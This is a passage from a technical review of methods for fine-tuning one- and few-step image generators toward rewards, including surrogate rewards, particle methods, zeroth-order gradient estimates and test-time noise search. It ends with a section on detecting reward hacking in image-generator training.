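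A simpler alternative, which penalises the perceptual distance between each picture and the reference picture generated from the same noise, did slightly worse than the reference drift on all four scores, by margins ranging from 0.03 on the aesthetic score to 0.24 on CLIP similarity. None of these scores measures variety or distance from the reference distribution, although such a term is meant to preserve variety and limit that distance.

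The normalisation may explain part of the small effect. An ordinary penalty pulls harder the further the generator moves from the reference. The estimator instead gives the reference drift the same overall size at each kernel width, however much the two generators differ, unless the raw field falls below a small floor. The weight λ therefore fixes the ratio between the two fields, and the pull towards the reference does not strengthen as the generator moves away. According to the earlier manuscript, some runs also used extra penalties to keep outputs or features near the reference. If the run without reference drift included one of these, the comparison would understate the effect of removing all restraint.

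### Learning from a fixed set of preferences

Jiang and colleagues also tried DrPO offline, using winners and losers from an existing collection of preference pairs instead of new candidates. On SD-Turbo, this improved PickScore slightly more than their DPO baselines did. The gain appears to be a few tenths of a point, compared with 1.6 points online, because the untuned generator starts at 21.88 and the plot's vertical axis is marked only from 21.8 to 22.2. Most of DrPO's advantage in the main table may therefore come from ranking pictures from the current generator.

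The authors give two reasons why the offline version is fragile. The stored pictures may lie far from anything the generator makes, and many collections have only one pair per prompt. With one pair, m⁺ is the winner and m⁻ the loser, so V points from the loser to the winner for every candidate. The one-step DPO baseline pushes in the same direction, so the two methods differ only in how strongly they move each picture and in the reference drift, which may be why their results are so close.

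Jiang and colleagues suggest using larger sets of pairs or borrowing pairs from similar prompts, either of which would make the field depend on position again. In a related proposal, *DualDrift*, Jung, Kim and colleagues argue that the usual drift can leave many training images underused because it computes corrections from the generated sample's side. They add a forward drift, in which each training image assigns corrections to the generated samples. With offline preferences, every stored winner would then have some influence even if no candidate is close to it, though a winner that the generator can't yet approach may still be a poor guide to the next small step.

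## Learning a differentiable substitute for the reward

DrPO computes its drift field from 24 pictures, uses it for one update and discards it. A neural network called a surrogate reward can instead be trained on the rankings from thousands of batches to predict which pictures get higher rewards. The surrogate has a gradient even if the target reward has none, so the generator can be trained on it by gradient ascent.

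If R_ψ(x, c) is the surrogate and ψ its weights, the generator's update is the chain rule with one factor replaced:

(∂x/∂θ)ᵀ ∇ₓ R_ψ(x, c).

The target reward r only scores finished images. The surrogate learns to imitate r from these scores, and the generator follows the surrogate's gradient. No derivative passes through r, so r can be an object counter or a person pressing a button.

### Learning from pairs

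Jia and colleagues presented their surrogate method, LaSRO (Latent-space Surrogate Reward Optimization), at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. Their surrogate learns from pairs of pictures for the same prompt. The target reward picks the winner x⁺ and the loser x⁻, and the surrogate has to give the winner the higher score. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, converts the two scores into a probability that x⁺ wins:

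P(x⁺ beats x⁻) = exp(R_ψ(x⁺)) / [exp(R_ψ(x⁺)) + exp(R_ψ(x⁻))] = σ(Δ), with Δ = R_ψ(x⁺) − R_ψ(x⁻).

The Bradley–Terry loss is −log σ(Δ). Its derivative with respect to Δ is −(1 − σ(Δ)), so training concentrates on the pairs that the surrogate gets wrong. The derivative's magnitude is 0.88 for a pair with Δ = −2 but only 0.12 for one with Δ = 2.

The surrogate learns the order of the images from this loss, but not the scale of the reward. Once it ranks every training pair correctly, doubling all its scores lowers the loss further. For example, doubling Δ from 2 to 4 reduces the loss from 0.127 to 0.018. The steepness of the surrogate therefore depends partly on how long it trains, so the generator's update needs some form of normalisation.

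A smooth surrogate network can also provide a gradient where the reward has none. For example, an object counter might score a picture of two apples 0 and a picture of three apples 1, with no usable gradient in between. A surrogate that has learned to score the three-apple picture higher must rise somewhere between the two. If it rises gradually, its gradient can guide the generator from two apples toward three.

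### The surrogate in LaSRO

LaSRO's surrogate scores latents, so its gradient reaches the generator without passing through the image decoder, which saves memory and time. Its backbone is the first half of Segmind-Vega, a pretrained diffusion model, and a few convolution layers then reduce the features to one number. A diffusion model suits this task because it has already learned to relate latents to prompts. Jia and colleagues also tried CLIP and BLIP, two networks pretrained on images and captions, as the backbone. They trained these on latents too, but the fine-tuned generator did worse.

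The first stage trains only the surrogate. For each prompt, the generator f_θ makes several one-step latents x₁ = f_θ(z) and two-step latents x₂ = f_θ(x₁ + Z), where Z is the injected noise. The decoder turns each latent into an image, which is scored with the target reward. The best and worst one-step images form one pair, and the best and worst two-step images form another. This trains the surrogate on both kinds of image that it will later be used to improve.

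Taking the best and worst of several pictures helps when the reward has few possible values. If a checker passes 8% of pictures, the chance of getting both a pass and a failure is 15% for a random pair and about 39% for a group of six. Jia and colleagues use groups of six for their two non-differentiable rewards. They state a group size of one for ImageReward, which presumably means one pair, since a single picture would leave nothing to compare.

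Pre-training the surrogate on ImageReward took 30,000 steps, or about 12 hours on eight H100 processors. For the other two rewards, Jia and colleagues started from the ImageReward surrogate and trained for 2,000 and 10,000 more steps.

### Tuning the generator and refreshing the surrogate

The second stage alternates between the two networks. The generator first trains for N₁ steps on the loss

L = 500 L_LCM − 0.5 S[R_ψ(x₁)] − S[R_ψ(x₂)].

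The paper prints plus signs before the last two terms, which would make the generator lower its reward. L_LCM is the original consistency-distillation loss on 700,000 image–prompt pairs, which preserves the generator's ability to make ordinary pictures. S normalises the surrogate's score by subtracting a moving average and dividing by the moving 90th percentile of the result, then caps the value at 1, so pictures above the cap get no further push from the reward.

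The cap limits how far training can raise any picture's surrogate score, but it may take effect too early for some prompts. The two pictures in each training pair share a prompt, so adding a constant to all the surrogate's scores for that prompt does not change its loss. The moving average, as printed, does not distinguish between prompts, so if one prompt's constant happens to be high, even its poor pictures may exceed the cap and stop improving.

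During these steps, the target reward also scores the new pictures, and the best and worst go into a buffer. The surrogate then trains on the buffer for N₂ steps, and the cycle starts again with an empty buffer. For ImageReward, N₁ and N₂ are both 1. For a reward based on captions, 50 surrogate steps follow every 10 generator steps. For ImageReward, the second stage took about 48 hours on the same eight processors, so the two stages together used about 480 processor-hours.

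### Off-policy exploration and value functions

The surrogate's gradient avoids two of the obstacles that Jia and colleagues found when applying policy gradients to two-step generation. It reaches the generator's final, deterministic call, and exploration does not depend on injected noise. LaSRO varies the initial noise z as well as Z, and it can compare any two images for the same prompt, however they were generated.

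Jia and colleagues call this off-policy exploration, which in reinforcement learning means learning from actions that the current policy did not choose. The term is a little loose here because the second-stage pictures still come from the current generator. Their formulation also treats z as part of the random starting state, which on-policy methods can vary too. Unlike those methods, a surrogate can be trained without a record of how probable each picture was, so it could learn just as well from photographs or another generator's output.

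They also connect LaSRO to value-based reinforcement learning, in which a network learns how good each action is and the policy follows its judgement. The usual training target for such a network is the immediate reward plus γ times the best value available at the next step. Setting γ to zero removes the second part, and for the two-step generator the loss becomes

E[(R_ψ(x₁, c) − r(x₁, c))²] + E[(R_ψ(x₂, c) − r(x₂, c))²].

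LaSRO replaces these squared errors with rankings. With γ = 0, however, the network no longer predicts future rewards, and predicting them is the main difference between learning a value function and ordinary supervised learning. This doesn't matter for a one-step generator, because there are no later steps and an image's value is its reward.

### LaSRO's results with one and two steps

The main test optimizes ImageReward without using its gradient. The generator is a latent consistency model distilled from SSD-1B, a smaller relative of Stable Diffusion XL. The baselines are RLCM, PSO and GORS-LCM, which generates six pictures, keeps the best and distils on it. The table gives ImageReward scores on prompts from MJHQ-30K, which LaSRO did not train on.

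| Generator | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| SSD-1B consistency model, untuned | 0.609 | 0.781 |
| With RLCM | – | 0.830 |
| With PSO | – | 0.821 |
| With GORS-LCM | – | 0.836 |
| With LaSRO | 0.946 | 0.998 |
| SDXL-Turbo, untuned | 0.817 | 0.839 |
| With LaSRO | 0.904 | 0.957 |

With two steps, LaSRO gained 0.217 points, compared with 0.055 for the best baseline. With one step, LaSRO gained 0.337 points, and the tuned generator scored higher than the untuned one did with two steps. These were strong results for 2024–25, but the table has no one-step baseline scores, and RLCM was run with far fewer steps than the eight or more in its original setting.

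The gain on SDXL-Turbo is smaller, probably because Jia and colleagues had to cut the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸. They could not use the model's original distillation loss, which would have kept the generator from changing too much, because it requires a discriminator that Stability AI had not released. DrPO also improved SDXL-Turbo at one step, but with a different target and different prompts, so the two sets of results do not show which method works better.

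ImageReward is both the training target and the evaluation metric in this table. Jia and colleagues used FID as a check, choosing the checkpoint with the lowest FID from each training run. They plot FID against ImageReward for checkpoints from 1,000 to 5,000 updates, and LaSRO has the better trade-off. But the comparison includes no second preference score, so it is weak evidence on whether people would prefer the new images.

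The two other rewards are a better test of the claim about missing gradients. One averages a vision-language model's answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the subject exists and has the right attribute. The other is a caption-based reward like the one Black and colleagues built. LaSRO outperformed GORS-LCM on both, while the other baselines were unstable and did worse than GORS-LCM. The paper shows these results only as curves and only for two steps.

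In one ablation, Jia and colleagues replaced the surrogate with ImageReward itself and used its exact gradient, but the generator's ImageReward score rose less than with the surrogate. They suggest that the surrogate tolerates noise in the reward better. A smoother gradient can work better over long distances. For example, r(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) rises steadily apart from small ripples, but its exact derivative, 1 + 10 cos(100x), is negative at about 47% of all points. A surrogate that ignores the ripples has a slope of 1 everywhere. Smoothing would hurt, however, if the fine detail mattered.

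### TDM-R1: a reward for each point on the path

LaSRO learns from the best and worst pictures in a group and ignores how far apart their scores are. *TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) uses every picture and weights it by its score. Its generator comes from Trajectory Distribution Matching (TDM), which distils a diffusion model into one that needs only a few network calls, four in the experiments.

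A TDM generator follows a deterministic path from its initial noise. This rules out a DDPO-style policy gradient, but it makes rewards easier to assign to points along the path. Each point leads to only one finished picture, so that picture's score is the exact score of the point. If the later steps were random, a single finished picture would give only a noisy estimate of the point's score. In an ablation with random steps, training was slower and ended at a lower score.

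For each prompt, TDM-R1 generates 24 pictures, scores them and standardises the scores within the group, as GRPO does, to give each picture an advantage Aᵢ. Pictures with positive advantages form one group and those with negative advantages the other, and the surrogate R_φ learns to prefer the first group. With each picture weighted by the size of its advantage, the loss is

L = −log σ(Σ Aᵢ R_φ(xᵢ, c)).

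With two pictures, dividing by the population standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1, and the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. If six of 24 pictures pass a yes-or-no check, each pass gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Each picture with the rarer result gets an advantage that is larger in absolute value, and the advantages still add up to zero.

The surrogate itself is a comparison between two diffusion models:

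R_φ(x, c) = λ log[p_φ(x | c) / p_ref(x | c)] + constant.

DPO uses this formula to express a reward through densities, and the constant drops out of the loss because the advantages sum to zero. Both p_φ and p_ref denoise in many small steps, so training can compare their denoising errors instead of computing the log-ratio. A picture scores well if p_φ denoises it better than p_ref does. The likelihoods are those of the surrogate, so TDM-R1 never has to compute one for the fast generator.

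p_ref is a moving average of past versions of p_φ. If p_φ stopped changing, p_ref would converge to it and the surrogate R_φ would become constant across images. R_φ therefore measures how p_φ has recently changed, and the same score can mean different things at different points in training. Luo and colleagues report that a fixed p_ref gave lower scores and less stable training.

The generator maximises this surrogate while paying a price for leaving the original diffusion model, the teacher. The price is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p_θ‖p_teacher), measured after adding noise to the pictures. The noise gives both distributions a density even if the generator's clean pictures fill only a thin surface. Apart from scaling, each noisy picture x_t moves along

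∇R_φ(x_t) + μ[∇ log p_teacher(x_t) − ∇ log p_θ(x_t)],

where μ sets the strength of the pull toward the teacher. DrPO's reference drift estimates the same kind of difference with kernels. TDM-R1 instead takes the first slope in the brackets from the teacher and trains another diffusion model on the generator's current output to estimate the second. By default, μ makes the reward part of the gradient twice as large as the pull toward the teacher. To save memory, Luo and colleagues also leave out part of the surrogate's derivative, and they found no effect on performance.

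### TDM-R1's results with four steps

The main experiments start from a four-step version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and train it separately on GenEval and on text rendering. To compute the text reward, divide the number of character edits needed to correct the lettering by the length of the requested text, then subtract the result from 1, with a minimum reward of zero. For example, a sign that should read "OPEN" but reads "OPEM" scores 0.75.

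| Generator | Network calls | GenEval | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original diffusion model | 80 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 5.39 | 0.87 | 22.34 |
| Four-step generator, untuned | 4 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 0.99 | 22.36 |
| Tuned on GenEval | 4 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 5.42 | 1.11 | 22.39 |
| Tuned on text | 4 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 5.45 | 1.09 | 22.62 |

Both target rewards rose sharply, and none of the held-out scores fell. On GenEval, the largest gain was in placing objects correctly, which rose from 0.23 to 0.93, while counting rose from 0.49 to 0.88. DrPO's gains on the same tasks were much smaller, but it tuned an older, one-step generator.

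Flow-GRPO and DGPO, two methods for many-step diffusion models, started from the same original model and reached slightly higher GenEval scores than TDM-R1, 0.95 and 0.97. However, they needed 80 calls per image, and their aesthetic scores fell to 5.25 and 5.31. TDM-R1 also outperformed p_φ, the surrogate used to train it, which scored 0.89 on GenEval with 80 calls when used as an image generator.

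Luo and colleagues tuned the four-step model on two human-preference rewards, ImageReward and HPS, using only their values, and both scores rose. They also tuned Z-Image, which has 6 billion parameters, on HPSv3. The tuned model scored 9.90 with four calls. Z-Image-Turbo, an existing four-call version, scored 9.13, and the original model scored 7.32 with 100 calls. The tuned model also beat Turbo on GenEval, 0.77 to 0.73, which they did not use in training. The weights they released are a small add-on to Z-Image-Turbo and also use four calls.

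The abstract of *TDM-R1* (ICML 2026) describes the method as suitable for one- and few-step generators with 0.6 to 6 billion parameters, but gives no one-step scores. All the results above use four steps. The method should work with one step in principle, because the group loss and the pull toward the teacher need only finished images. Assigning rewards along the path would then serve no purpose, and it is unknown whether the gains would be as large. Of the two methods, only LaSRO has published one-step results.

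### Where the surrogate is wrong

A surrogate adds a source of error that the other methods lack. It may misrank two pictures that the target reward ranks correctly, and training then pushes the generator toward the worse one. This is easier to detect than exploitation of a flaw in the target reward itself, because training already computes the target reward, which stalls or falls while the surrogate's score rises.

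The problem can arise even if the surrogate makes no mistakes on its training data. Suppose a generator produces numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the true reward is r(x) = −(x − 1)², which peaks at 1. Larger numbers in that range have a higher reward, so the surrogate R(x) = x ranks every pair correctly. A generator trained to maximize R will pass the peak and keep going. Moving from x = 0 to x = 3 raises the surrogate's score from 0 to 3 but lowers the true reward from −1 to −4.

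Refreshing the surrogate solves the problem in this example. Once the generator's numbers lie between 1 and 2, the smaller number in every new pair wins. The surrogate then learns a negative slope, so the generator starts producing smaller numbers. Luo and colleagues call this loop "GAN-like" because it resembles adversarial training.

Both papers found that refreshing the surrogate helped. LaSRO's generator reached a lower ImageReward when the surrogate stayed fixed after pre-training, and TDM-R1 improved faster and further with a refreshed surrogate than with a frozen one. The TDM-R1 comparison does not isolate the effect of refreshing, because the frozen surrogate came from a diffusion model tuned with DGPO and had therefore learned from a different generator's images.

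The speed at which the surrogate is corrected also matters. LaSRO updates it with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, about 330 times lower than in pre-training, and for ImageReward it takes only one such step per generator update. If the generator moved quickly into a region where the surrogate was badly wrong, the correction could take a long time. The distillation loss makes this less likely by slowing the generator's changes. Jia and colleagues do not report how often the surrogate ranks new pairs correctly, which would show whether it stays accurate as the generator changes.

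New samples correct the surrogate's errors only for the kinds of pictures the generator produces. If the surrogate overrates a kind of picture, the generator makes more of it, and the target reward's scores reveal the error. The generator makes fewer of the pictures that the surrogate underrates, so those errors may never be corrected. In the example, suppose the true reward had a second, higher peak at −5. The surrogate would score that region lowest of all, the generator would move away from it, and no sample would reveal the mistake. A generator can lose a good kind of image in this way even though the target reward never gave it a low score.

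Ranking within a batch also misses changes that lower every picture's reward equally. This follows from both losses, though neither paper discusses it. Suppose the generator adds a faint texture to every picture, lowering each one's true reward by one point. Two pictures that would have scored 3 and 2 now score 2 and 1. The winner and the advantages stay the same, so neither loss reflects the drop. The surrogate can learn to penalize the texture only if some pictures have more of it than others. LaSRO empties its buffer after every cycle, which removes the older, cleaner pictures that could have exposed the change. Keeping some of them and pairing them with new pictures for the same prompt would help. So would training the surrogate on the scores themselves, as in the squared-error loss above, because the loss would then penalize it for predicting 3 when a picture scores 2.

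## Moving samples as interacting particles, with reward slopes estimated from scores alone

A surrogate has to learn the reward's slope from many scored pictures. A developer can also estimate the slope at a single picture by shifting the picture slightly in random directions and comparing the scores of the shifted copies. FAV, which Lee and colleagues published in May 2026, can use such estimates. It treats the pictures for one prompt as interacting particles and moves them together toward the reward-tilted distribution. The main version uses the exact reward gradient, and most of the published results come from it. Only a variant called FAV-B estimates the slope from reward values.

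### Three forces on each picture

FAV builds on Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), which *Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2016) introduced as a general way to approximate a distribution with a set of points. SVGD moves all the points in small steps, choosing the smooth movement that reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target fastest. For the tilted target, the direction for a picture x is

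φ(x) = E_x′[k(x′, x) ∇log p_ref(x′) + β k(x′, x) ∇r(x′) + ∇_x′ k(x′, x)],

where x′ runs over all the particles, including x, and k(x′, x) = exp(−‖x′ − x‖²/(2σ²)). The term with p_ref pulls x toward pictures that the reference generator often makes, and the term with r pushes it up the reward. The last term equals k(x′, x)(x − x′)/σ², which points from x′ to x and so drives the particles apart. Each particle also borrows the slopes at its neighbours' positions, with the nearest counting most.

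An example with two particles shows the effect of repulsion. Suppose the reference is a one-dimensional Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, r(x) = x, and β = σ = 1. The target then has mean 1 and variance 1. Without repulsion, both particles end at 1, the target's peak, whereas with repulsion they settle at about 0.26 and 1.74. Their variance is then 0.55, still below the target's variance of 1. A single particle has no neighbour to repel it, so it moves to the peak.

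### Estimating the reference and training the generator

The reference generator has no usable density, so Lee and colleagues estimate ∇log p_ref from samples with Gaussian kernels, as DrPO does in its reference drift. With m_ref(x′) for the kernel-weighted mean of the reference pictures near x′, the estimate is (m_ref(x′) − x′)/σ², and the field becomes

φ(x) = E_x′[k(x′, x) ((m_ref(x′) − x′)/σ² + β∇r(x′) + (x − x′)/σ²)].

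The generator then learns the movement with the same stop-gradient regression that drifting models use. For images, FAV computes both φ and the loss on the features of a frozen encoder ψ. When the reward is a neural network, ψ is that network's image encoder, so two images count as close if the network represents them similarly. Each update covers eight prompts or classes, with 16 generated and 16 reference images for each.

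The kernel estimate has the same kind of guarantee as the one in Lee, Sim and colleagues' version of DPO, and the image experiments are again far from meeting its condition, which requires Nσᵈ to grow without limit. Lee and colleagues use N = 16 reference pictures and σ ≈ 0.39, and CLIP, the encoder for the aesthetic score, produces d = 768 features, so Nσᵈ is about 10⁻³¹⁵. They acknowledge that a finite set of reference samples may introduce errors, particularly in high dimensions, and that working in feature space reduces the problem but doesn't fully solve it.

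With so few samples, the weights in m_ref probably concentrate on the nearest reference pictures, so the reference term pulls each picture toward them. This pull is crude, but when Lee and colleagues removed it, the generator collapsed, even though the aesthetic score rose much higher. Removing the repulsion caused only a small loss of diversity, so on images the repulsion contributes less than one might expect from the two-particle example.

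### A toy test with eight clusters

The toy test avoids the problem of high dimensions by using two-dimensional data, which form eight clusters on a ring. The reward is higher for some clusters than others, so their target shares range from almost nothing to about a quarter. Lee and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder (an older kind of one-step generator), a drifting model and a MeanFlow model on the data, then fine-tuned each with FAV. They compared FAV with a policy gradient with a penalty for leaving the reference, and with Adjoint Matching, which uses the reward gradient to train a noisy many-step sampler.

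FAV came closest to the target in Kullback–Leibler divergence in every setting, including MeanFlow with 2 to 16 steps. The two baselines got much worse as the number of steps fell, and Lee and colleagues did not apply them to one-step generators because adapting them is not straightforward.

Part of the baselines' decline may come from how Lee and colleagues adapted them. Both methods need random steps, so they treated MeanFlow's average velocity as an instantaneous one and added noise at each step. This approximation is least accurate when the steps are few and long. The reward in this test is also smooth, so FAV could follow its exact gradient, while the policy gradient method used only reward values. The result supports the claim that FAV can reach a tilted target when it has accurate reward slopes and enough samples, a much easier setting than fine-tuning on images with a black-box reward.

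### FAV-B: measuring the slope with pairs of scores

SVGD in its plain form needs the gradient of the target, and Yan and Zhou (2021), in *Stein variational gradient descent with local approximations*, replace a missing gradient with that of a neural-network surrogate, which they refine as the particles move. FAV-B trains no extra network. It replaces ∇r(x) with

ĝ(x) = (1/K) Σ [(r(x + ηuₖ) − r(x − ηuₖ))/(2η)] uₖ,

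where each uₖ is a vector of standard Gaussian noise and η is a small number. On average, ĝ gives the slope of a smoothed reward, E[r(x + ηu)], which exists even where r itself jumps.

Scoring on both sides of x reduces the variance of the estimate. *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search* (2022) describes a simpler estimator, r(x + ηu)u/η, which scores only one side and often has high variance in practice. If the reward is file size, a picture is 31 KB and η = 0.005, this estimator multiplies each random direction by about 6,200, whether or not that direction changes the file size. Subtracting the score on one side from the score on the other cancels the 31 KB they share.

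For the JPEG experiments, Lee and colleagues used iMeanFlow, an improved version of MeanFlow, with four steps on ImageNet at 256×256 pixels. They shifted the latents before decoding because JPEG compression has no feature encoder. They state K = 16 directions and η = 0.005 for a similar test with the aesthetic score. With 16 directions, estimating one slope requires decoding and compressing 32 pictures, so an update with 128 generated pictures requires 4,096.

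The baseline was Flow-GRPO with a penalty for moving away from the reference. Flow-GRPO is a policy gradient method that adds noise to the generator's steps so that their probabilities can be computed. Using it again required treating the average velocity as instantaneous. In the same training time, FAV-B reached a substantially higher reward than Flow-GRPO for both small and large files.

Lee and colleagues also say that FAV-B trains about 1.5 times as fast as Flow-GRPO. They presumably mean the time needed to reach a given reward, because each update on the small-file task took longer with FAV-B (60.1 seconds) than with Flow-GRPO (21.5 seconds). FAV-B ran for 40 updates and Flow-GRPO for 120, or about 40 and 43 minutes at these speeds, so the comparison at equal time is fair. But it covers only reward and speed, so it would not reveal whether a generator made its files smaller by blurring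 the pictures.

### Why the estimated slope is noisy

Suppose that η is small enough for each pair of scores to give the exact slope along its direction. If g is the true gradient and n the number of random directions, or probes, the estimate is

ĝ = (1/n) Σ uₖ(uₖ · g).

Its average is g, so it is unbiased. Its length is the problem. In the average of ‖ĝ‖², each probe paired with itself contributes (d + 2)‖g‖², and each pair of different probes contributes ‖g‖². With n terms of the one kind and n(n − 1) of the other,

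E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² [n(d + 2) + n(n − 1)]/n² = ‖g‖² (n + d + 1)/n.

The component of ĝ along g has an average length of ‖g‖, so the squared cosine of the angle between the two is approximately

cos² ≈ n/(n + d + 1).

| Space | Dimensions | Probes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 768 | 16 | 0.14 |
| ImageNet latents | 4,096 | 16 | 0.06 |
| SD-Turbo latents | 16,384 | 16 | 0.03 |
| SD-Turbo latents | 16,384 | 24 | 0.04 |
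| SD-Turbo latents | 16,384 | 5,462 | 0.50 |

A cosine of 0.04 means that the estimated direction is almost perpendicular to the true gradient. A small step along it raises the reward only 4% as much as an equally long step along the gradient. With 24 probes, the estimate is also about 26 times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of the excess is random movement.

The noise in the slope estimates comes from sampling a few directions out of thousands, so more accurate scores would not reduce it. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that a one-probe estimate has variance (d − 1)‖g‖² even when the slope along the random direction is exact.

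### What averaging and smaller spaces can recover

The slope estimates for individual pictures can be poor, because the generator's weights respond to the average over many prompts and noise vectors. Random errors tend to cancel in this average, while changes that help most pictures add up. If the 128 generated pictures in a FAV-B update all had the same gradient, their probes would together provide 2,048 directions, and the cosine between the estimated and true gradients in ImageNet latents would rise from 0.06 to 0.58.

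Real pictures have different gradients, so averaging helps less, and how much it helps depends on the reward. It works well for file size, because removing fine texture makes almost any picture's file smaller. Moving a clock to the left of a dog requires a different change in each picture, so averaging could remove much of the signal along with the noise.

Using a smaller space reduces d directly. Lee and colleagues shift the encoder's features instead of the latents whenever possible. For the aesthetic score, they shifted CLIP features, and FAV-B improved the reward more than Flow-GRPO, though less efficiently than FAV with the exact gradient. This only works if the scorer accepts shifted features. The aesthetic predictor does, because it is a small network on top of CLIP, but an object detector or a remote scoring service accepts only finished images. The smaller space is therefore often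 unavailable for rewards that have no gradient.

Slopes are also hard to estimate when the reward changes in sudden jumps. In a space of 16,384 dimensions, a probe with η = 0.005 has a total length of about 0.64, but it typically moves only 0.005 along any one direction. If an object count changes only after a larger movement in a particular direction, almost every probe gives the same count on both sides. The estimated slope is then zero, which leaves FAV-B with only the pull toward the reference and the repulsion. A larger η moves the samples further, but it also adds more noise to the pictures being counted.

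### Tests on one-step generators

Lee and colleagues tested FAV-B only with four steps, and later tests with one step were less favourable. In *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation*, Wang, Cheng and Ying (2026) fine-tuned SANA-Sprint, a 1.6-billion-parameter text-to-image generator, on GenEval. FAV with estimated slopes left its score at 0.73, while DrPO raised it to 0.75 and their own method, RWTD, raised it to 0.80.

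When Wang and colleagues trained the same generator on the preference score HPSv2 and gave FAV the reward gradient, the score rose from 30.31 to 35.74. Without the gradient, DrPO reached 32.04 and RWTD 32.45. FAV can tune this one-step generator when it has the exact gradient. Its failure on GenEval, where it had to estimate the gradient, is consistent with the calculation above, although the two tasks also differ in other ways.

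Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, found limited or no improvement from FAV-B on one-step versions of SD-Turbo and SANA-Sprint. They rewarded high aesthetic scores and small JPEG files, so FAV-B's success with file size at four steps did not extend to one step. Several of them also worked on FAV, so a careless implementation is less likely. However, both teams were promoting their own methods, and neither result shows what many more probes would achieve.

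RWTD also moves a batch of pictures together, but without estimating a slope. For each prompt, it generates pictures with the current generator and the reference generator, and weights them by exp(βr). An optimal-transport calculation in feature space divides the weighted pictures among the current ones, so each current picture gets its own weighted mean as a destination. The generator learns to move part of the way there. On SANA-Sprint, the largest gain was in the score for placing objects correctly, which rose from 0.54 to 0.73. To test the matching, Wang and colleagues assigned destinations at random while keeping the reward weights. When they trained the generator on HPSv2 this way, its PickScore and CLIP similarity fell below their untuned values, whereas both rose with the matching. The benefit therefore depends on which good picture each sample moves toward, as well as on the weights.

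### Searching while generating

A developer can also leave the generator unchanged and search for a good noise vector each time someone requests a picture. Best-of-N generates N pictures and keeps the one with the highest reward. It needs no reward gradient, but its returns diminish quickly. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the highest reward among 32 pictures is on average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and among 256 pictures about 2.8.

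*ReNO* (2024) introduced a search that uses the reward gradient. It backpropagates from the reward through a one-step generator to the noise vector, which it improves over 10 to 50 iterations. In the original experiments, this took 20 to 50 seconds per picture. ZeNO searches the noise without a gradient.

Lee and colleagues compared FAV with search on four-step iMeanFlow, and Shin and colleagues compared several searches with their own method, NPO, on one-step SD-Turbo. Both groups used the aesthetic score as the target.

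| Generator | Method | Uses reward gradient | Seconds per picture | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iMeanFlow | Best-of-256 | No | 28.6 | 5.68 |
| | ReNO, 50 iterations | Yes | 17.9 | 6.52 |
| | FAV | In training | 0.1 | 6.61 |
| SD-Turbo | Untuned | – | 0.06 | 6.09 |
| | Best-of-32 | No | 2.51 | 6.57 |
| | ReNO | Yes | 2.42 | 6.52 |
| | ZeNO | No | 30.78 | 6.50 |
| | NPO | No | 0.15 | 6.46 |

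FAV generates pictures about 180 times as fast as ReNO and 280 times as fast as best-of-256, because its generator has already learned how to move the samples. These figures exclude the 67 minutes of training (200 updates of about 20 seconds each). If the times are comparable, FAV's total time, including training, falls below ReNO's after about 230 pictures. Search methods such as ReNO and best-of-256 remain attractive for a handful of pictures or for a reward that changes often. They also work for any new prompt, whereas Lee and colleagues trained and tested this version of FAV on the same 32 ImageNet classes.

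A search can need many more generator calls without a gradient. On SD-Turbo, ZeNO needed 482 calls to reach about the same score as ReNO did with 13. Best-of-32 scored slightly higher than both, so a simple search can be enough when the generator already makes good pictures fairly often.

NPO does the search during training and leaves the generator frozen. It trains a second network, a small flow model, to turn Gaussian noise into noise that leads to high rewards. If the new noise follows the Gaussian density multiplied by exp(βr(G(z))) and renormalised, the frozen generator's pictures follow exactly the reward-tilted distribution. Shin and colleagues approximate the flow model's likelihood from its training error, which lets them train it with a policy gradient that uses only reward values. In their one-step tests, NPO raised the rewards that FAV-B and Flow-GRPO had barely improved. With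 the extra network, generating a picture takes about 2.6 times as long as with the untuned generator.

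## Reward hacking

All the methods described so far try to raise a score the developer chooses. That score usually stands in for something harder to measure, as PickScore does for people's preferences, so any of these methods can lead to reward hacking, where the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

### How to test for it

To test for reward hacking, a developer must state the intended quality before training and choose a measure of it that training does not use, such as human ratings or a held-out score. The developer then records the target reward and this measure at several checkpoints. If the reward keeps rising while the other measure stalls or falls, the generator is probably hacking the reward.

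A quality score can drop for reasons other than reward hacking. The developer may have asked for the change, as when a generator tuned to produce only dogs gets a worse FID. Training can also damage images for reasons unrelated to the reward, as when squared error blurs them. To estimate this damage roughly, developers can run a control that shuffles the rewards within each batch, train it for the same number of updates, and measure how far the held-out score falls. Surrogate error differs from hacking because it stops the target reward itself from rising.

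A reward that passes the test with one generator can fail it with another. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro, which is not a one-step model, on the human-preference score HPS. GPT-4o then rated the pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality.

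| Janus-Pro model | Training | Consistency | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | None | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| | HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 7 billion parameters | None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| | HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The small model improved on all three ratings. The large model's pictures became more attractive but less realistic, which is hacking if the developer wanted realism. A weak generator probably has more room to improve in ways that raise both the reward and the judge's ratings. But even the small model's scores fell on two automatic measures of how well pictures match their prompts during HPS training, although GPT-4o rated consistency higher.

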